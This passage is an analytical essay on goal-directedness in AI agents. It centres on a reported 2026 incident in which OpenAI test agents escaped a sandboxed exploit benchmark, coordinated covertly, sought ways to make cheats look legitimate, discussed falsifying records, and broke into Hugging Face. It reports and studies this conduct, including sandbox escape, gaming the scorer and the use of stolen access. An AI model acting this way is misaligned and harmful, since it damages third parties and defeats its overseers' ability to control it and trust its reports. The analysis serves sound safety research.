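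One way to try to prevent reward hacking is to change the reward. Suppose a robot gets a point for each item it puts in a bin, and a room has ten pieces of rubbish on the floor. It earns ten points by tidying up, but if it tips the rubbish out and starts again it can earn twenty, then thirty. Now suppose its score is highest when it has binned exactly ten items and falls if it bins more or fewer. Once it has picked up all ten pieces, emptying the bin and starting again would lower its score. It could still cheat by binning the same can ten times. Kiefer thinks that rewards of this type, modelled on the way bodies keep their temperature steady, may make hacking harder. But he doesn't think they solve the underlying problem, because the program still follows a fixed rule that it has no motive to change.

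Kiefer's own theory is about hardware, so testing it would mean changing the hardware. Some experimental computers use physical noise as part of the calculation, which Kiefer considers closer to how living things work. Researchers could train one agent on such a computer and another on a digital one with the same amount of artificial randomness, check that both did the intended task equally well without a loophole, and then add one. Kiefer's theory predicts that the first agent would exploit the loophole less often. If both exploited it equally often, the physical source of the randomness probably wouldn't matter. Small agents in simple mazes would be enough for a first attempt.

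## Testing for goals in language-model agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. Without being asked to, hundreds of the agents got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers can study machine goals more directly in this case than by comparing machines with cells, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked and investigators have been able to search it.

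### The July 2026 incident

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without the internet. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's programs. Some of the stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another.

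Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

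Within hours of the first messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag without attacking the program. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they got it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check. They therefore spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and searched Hugging Face partly for clues about how the scorer worked, although none of this could have improved their scores.

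This story is hard to tell without words like "concluded" and "looking for", and the investigators use them throughout. Dennett would call this a good reason to take the intentional stance. But the stance is useful only if we can say which goal to attribute, and the investigators don't entirely agree on that.

### What was the goal?

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was a reason for 97 agents, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts was a reason for 89. Sixty-six gave a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 gave helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30 per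 cent.

These figures are rough because nobody checked the labels in detail. The tools also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it tended to take on the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead names looking up solutions online as "a primary driver". The two accounts are closer than they sound, because either a solution or a way around the scorer would have helped an agent pass, and most of the 100 agents seem to have aimed for both. Asking what purpose these aims served is more useful than choosing between the accounts.

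| Possible goal | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the flag | This was the task | Most agents had the flag and carried on |
| Passing the test | Nearly all the agents that joined wanted to know how the scorer worked | Some agents gave up their own chance of passing |
| Helping other agents | Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks | Only 21 of the 100 gave this as a reason for joining |
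| Getting into Hugging Face | Hundreds of agents dropped other work to do it | At least one agent seemed to lose interest when it didn't help |

The goal of passing the test best fits the agents' behavior, though the evidence against it needs explaining. Agents sometimes volunteered for experiments that could end their own run so that others would learn something about the scorer. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they had little of their budget left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent that still had a large budget reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", so a sacrifice was rational. It seems to have valued other agents' success as well as its own.

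Getting into Hugging Face looks like a means to an end. An agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the program it was supposed to attack. When other agents looked for a connection and found none, the first agent seemed to lose interest. This resembles the behaviour of Dickinson's rat, which stops pressing the lever once the food has become unattractive. But the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

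Many of the other agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Wijk and colleagues describe them as broadly hoping to find something interesting and share it. So even if passing was the goal, few of these agents had worked out how the break-in would lead to a pass.

### Whose goal was it, and where did it come from?

Each agent had its own task, but the group also behaved as if it had a goal. One agent with an impossible task started the main message board and, about ten hours later, handed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a larger budget. In another case, the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, received no objections and replaced the file. The work continued after the agent responsible for it had dropped out, which shows persistence at the level of the group.

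Unlike neutrophils in a swarm, these agents wrote about the "collective", assigned one another jobs and vetoed one another's plans. The group's aim therefore appeared in its members' reasoning, which makes it easier to study than the aim of a swarm of cells. But the group was far from a single mind, since agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' tools had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. If only the coordinators had stopped, this would have been a good test of whether the group could recover without them. But so many agents stopped that activity could have fallen simply because fewer were left. The attack had also produced little useful for fooling the scorer.

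In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) writes that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and that another AI agent supplied it. This is true of the proposal to use Hugging Face, since the agent that started the message board also prompted the search for a way in. But only 25 of the 100 agents joined partly because another agent assigned them to, while 97 had a reason connected with the scorer, so most of them took up a suggestion that served an aim they already had.

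That aim came partly from OpenAI, which had told the agents to capture the flag. The agents disregarded its instruction to use only the intended flaw, which OpenAI attributes partly to training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages as training went on. OpenAI thinks this messaging began as a generalisation from tasks where agents were allowed to work together.

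OpenAI says only that the training may have contributed to the incident. Unlike the researchers who ran the maze experiments on misgeneralised goals, OpenAI had to reconstruct after the damage was done what its training had rewarded.

Impossible tasks clearly affected the agents' behaviour. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could pass honestly had less reason to look for help, so the same training might have done little harm if every task had been solvable.

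### Scoring a goal from choices

Judging motives from transcripts is slow, and two readers may disagree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, proposes a numerical measure of how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal.

The calculation starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a number. It uses a hypothetical chooser that favours outcomes with higher numbers, and the strength of this preference is adjustable. At zero strength the chooser picks at random, and at very high strength it always picks the best option. The calculation then finds the strength that best predicts what the real system does. The score is the improvement over random guessing in the log probability assigned to the system's actual choices.

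Suppose a mouse in a maze repeatedly chooses between two paths, and only one leads to cheese. It takes the path to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting chooser also takes that path with probability 0.9, while random guessing gives each path a probability of 0.5. The score is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The score is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. If the mouse goes to the cheese in nine of ten trials, that exact sequence of choices is about 40 times as likely under the cheese-seeking model as under random guessing. With two options, the highest possible score is ln 2, or about 0.69, which a mouse gets if it always goes to the cheese.

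| Share of choices that serve the goal | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The score rises slowly at first. If a mouse gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time, assuming that it wants cheese improves our predictions only a little, even though the mouse may look fairly determined. The maximum score also depends on the number of options. It is ln 2, or 0.69, with two options and ln 4, or 1.39, with four, so a score of 0.6 is close to the maximum in the first case but less than half of it in the second.

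A low score on a task can mean that the system isn't pursuing the goal or that it isn't very good at reaching it. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They measured how well a model could do the parts of a task, predicted its score on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared the prediction with its actual score.

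For example, suppose a coding agent finds a certain kind of bug 80 per cent of the time when that is its only task, and fixes 75 per cent of such bugs when shown where they are. If it uses both abilities fully, it should repair about 60 per cent of faulty programs. If it repairs only 30 per cent, something besides its skill at those two tasks is limiting it, perhaps that it stops looking too soon.

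In 2025, Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested performed below their abilities, and that encouraging instructions made only a moderate difference. OpenAI reports that its agents in 2026 rarely gave up, even on seemingly impossible tasks, and that the agents behind the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning. The earlier finding is therefore a poor guide to newer models. Low effort had also been a kind of accidental safeguard, because an agent that gives up early doesn't spend four days looking for a way around the scorer.

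### Objections to the score

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a score depends on how we describe the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, anything yellow or an end to its hunger. In a maze where the cheese is the only yellow object and the only food, all four descriptions get the same score.

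The Hugging Face incident has the same problem. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. If we treat joining as a choice between two options, the goal "attack Hugging Face" scores at least 0.37 nats. The goals "learn about the scorer" and "do what the other agents are doing" score the same, because they also predict joining. The score shows that the agents weren't choosing at random, but it doesn't distinguish between these goals.

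More varied tests can reduce this problem, for example by putting yellow plastic on one path and white cheese on the other. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that such tests can never rule out every rival description, since anyone can add another detail. In practice, a tester can stop once the remaining descriptions make the same predictions in every situation that matters.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure fails when a system can't affect the outcome. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse that searches every corner and one that wanders about both score zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result, saying that a system can't be directed towards something it can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

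Some of ExploitGym's tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, so any agent would score zero for that goal on them. Yet the agents' persistence on those tasks is some of the best evidence of what they were trying to do. Testers should check that success was possible before taking a zero to mean that an agent lacked the goal.

The agents' mistake about the scorer also makes their goal harder to test. They could have passed by submitting the flag, so breaking into Hugging Face did nothing for their scores. The break-in looks like an attempt to pass only if we calculate with the scorer the agents thought they faced. So we need to know what a system believes before we can score its goal, but Levine points out that we can't work out both from behaviour alone, because the same choices fit many combinations of goal and belief. An agent that attacks Hugging Face may want to pass and be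 wrong about the scorer, or it may be right about the scorer and want something else.

The third objection is that the mathematics becomes unmanageable when agents respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether its rival has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing, and the answer depends on what the rival expects it to do. The computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If 1,200 agents each choose once between two options, there are about 10³⁶¹ combinations.

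A tester can make a useful prediction without going through all of those combinations. The tester can treat the messages an agent receives as part of its surroundings and ask how it responds to them, much as a biologist treats signals from neighbouring cells. This approach does not account for bluffing, but the investigators found little sign that agents were trying to exploit one another's work. A more important limitation is that it does not account for agents copying one another. If an agent joins because it has seen hundreds join, its choice is weak evidence about any goal it had beforehand.

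### Can a relative measure be useful?

The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that a measure can depend on a model and still predict behaviour. Speed also depends on the chosen reference frame, since a seated train passenger is at rest relative to the train but moving fast relative to the track. We can still use speed to work out when the train will arrive. Similarly, we could combine a score for "wants to pass the test" with an assumption about what the agent believes to predict what it will do when a task turns out to be impossible.

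The comparison with speed isn't perfect, because nobody has a rule for converting a score for "wants cheese" into a score for "wants food", as we have for converting a speed relative to the train exactly into a speed relative to the track. Two laboratories that describe goals differently may therefore be unable to compare their scores. They can still fit each description to some of an agent's choices and compare how well each predicts the rest.

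Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept this reply. They don't reject such measures as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them only in suitable settings, which is a much weaker claim than their title suggests. They also say that attributing intentions works whenever it yields successful predictions. This is close to Dennett's view, and it doesn't make every attribution equally good. If the agents had wanted to damage Hugging Face, for example, we would expect them to have deleted things when they had the chance. One agent had enough access to shut down or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It held back because of the ethical risk, though it kept using its stolen access. This is only one case, but it counts against attributing that intention to the agents.

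They propose watching how groups of agents behave in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect goals. They compare this to training pilots in a simulator, and warn that running a dangerous system would be irresponsible unless the environment is controlled. OpenAI thought its environment was controlled. A simulation of capable agents is safe only if they can't get out of it, so researchers have to solve much of the safety problem before they can use this method on the agents that worry them most.

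### Looking inside the model

Researchers also look for a goal in the network itself. They often use a probe, a small program that learns to read some piece of information from a larger network. In 2024 Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained probes on the internal activity of networks that had learned from either a sparse or a frequent training signal. They assumed that the sparse signal produces goal-directedness. A probe that distinguishes the two groups of networks may therefore detect how a network was trained rather than whether it has a goal.

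In a simpler experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether a probe could identify a network's task from its raw parameters. Neither a linear probe nor a more flexible one did better than chance. The researchers concluded that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, because different networks can carry out the same task in very different ways.

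The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The networks only sorted points into two groups. They didn't act, meet obstacles or recover from them, so it is doubtful that they had goals. Each network must also have held enough information to do its task, even if the probe failed to read it. The result suggests that a generic probe may miss its target, especially if it reads a network's fixed parameters rather than its activity while it works.

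A more serious difficulty is that a system may not store its goal in the form that researchers expect. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study in which Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues recorded from the brains of mice and found cells that tracked a mouse's progress through a task, whatever the goal was. Someone who looked in those cells only for a specific goal, such as cheese, might have concluded that the mouse had no goal. A coding agent might similarly have a signal for "nearly finished" that looks the same whether the agent is fixing the program or deleting the test.

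If we know an agent's goal, we can sometimes work out what it believes from its choices. Levine explains a theorem of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt using an agent that has to choose between two treatments for a patient. Treatment A works only if the patient has a hidden condition, while B works 40 per cent of the time regardless. The experimenter slowly raises the probability of the condition, tells the agent each new value, and notes when it switches from B to A. If it switches at 50 per cent, it is acting as if A cures 80 per cent of patients with the condition, because A would then work 40 per cent of the time overall, the same as B. If it switches at 60 per cent, it is acting as if that cure rate is only 67 per cent.

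Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, enough experiments of this kind reveal the whole causal model that an agent's choices depend on. An agent that does well however its surroundings change must act on an accurate model of what causes what. Levine contrasts this with a thermostat, which will cool a cold room even further if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of the heater, because nothing in it keeps track of what its switch does.

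The theorem doesn't establish whether the picture is stored anywhere inside the agent, or in what form. It also applies only when the goal is known, and in the Hugging Face case we are trying to find the goal. But the agents wrote down their reasoning, and in the transcripts they state that the scorer would check how they got the flag. These statements give us a belief that we can't infer from their behaviour.

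Written reasoning is an incomplete record of what happens in a network, so the agents might have acted for reasons they never wrote down. Levine notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing anything. Still, the agents didn't write as though they expected anyone to judge their reasoning. They discussed how to falsify the record of their actions but not the record of their reasoning. Many also wrote that the attack was outside their task, which they would probably have left out if they had been trying to make a good impression.

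### An experiment that changes one belief

The agents' mistake about the scorer suggests a better test than any one of these methods. Researchers could rerun the same tasks in an environment that really is closed and tell half of the agents the truth, that the scorer checks only the flag. An agent that wants to pass should submit the flag and stop. If it also cares about the other agents, it should first tell them what the scorer checks. An agent that wants access to other people's computers for its own sake would keep looking for it.

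OpenAI has deactivated the research model, so the experiment would have to use GPT-5.6 Sol or a later model. Researchers could look for what changes inside the network when an agent learns the truth, alter that directly, and see whether the agent behaves as if it had been told. Heit and Tavener did something similar with neutrophils when they found the signal behind a preference and blocked it. With an AI agent, researchers can also start thousands of copies from the same state and change one sentence.

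No comparison with cells, such as with a neutrophil that follows one signal in preference to another, could predict whether an AI agent will stop once it can pass. We can already answer some simpler questions about these agents from the incident. They kept at a task for days, tried new routes when old ones closed, and passed their work on to one another, so they had persistence and plasticity by any ordinary standard. They also showed most of the capacities on Chai and Railton's list, including planning and learning from failed attempts.

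Even a clear result would leave questions open. If the agents that had the correct information stopped at once, we would know that passing was a goal for them in that test, but not what the same model would pursue in an office or a hospital. We might not know whether the network contains a lasting representation of that goal or constructs it from the instructions each time. We also would not learn whether an agent minds failing.

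### Does talk of agency shift the blame?

Critics of the word "agent" raised a different objection in 2025, arguing that talk of AI agency shifts blame from developers to their products. For example, saying that "the agents decided to attack Hugging Face" can make it sound as though OpenAI had no part in the attack.

OpenAI's account of the incident shows how this might happen. OpenAI calls the incident evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is accurate, but the incident resulted from people's decisions to run the models with reduced safeguards, give them a shared service they could misuse, and set them impossible tasks. OpenAI describes these decisions too, and says it could have responded earlier to some of the warning signs.

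The objection is a good reason to write carefully about such incidents, but it doesn't show that the agents lacked goals. When a dog bites a visitor, the owner may be to blame even though the dog did the biting, and is more responsible if they knew the dog tended to bite. Similarly, a developer with evidence that its agents will look for ways round a test has a stronger duty to contain them. Avoiding all talk of goals can also protect a developer from blame, since "the software malfunctioned" makes a foreseeable pattern of behaviour sound like bad luck.

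Blame depends on what people at OpenAI knew and could have done. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a team there saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier run of ExploitGym, where they found agents using such a board and reaching other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Eleven days later, the agents that would attack Hugging Face set up their own board.
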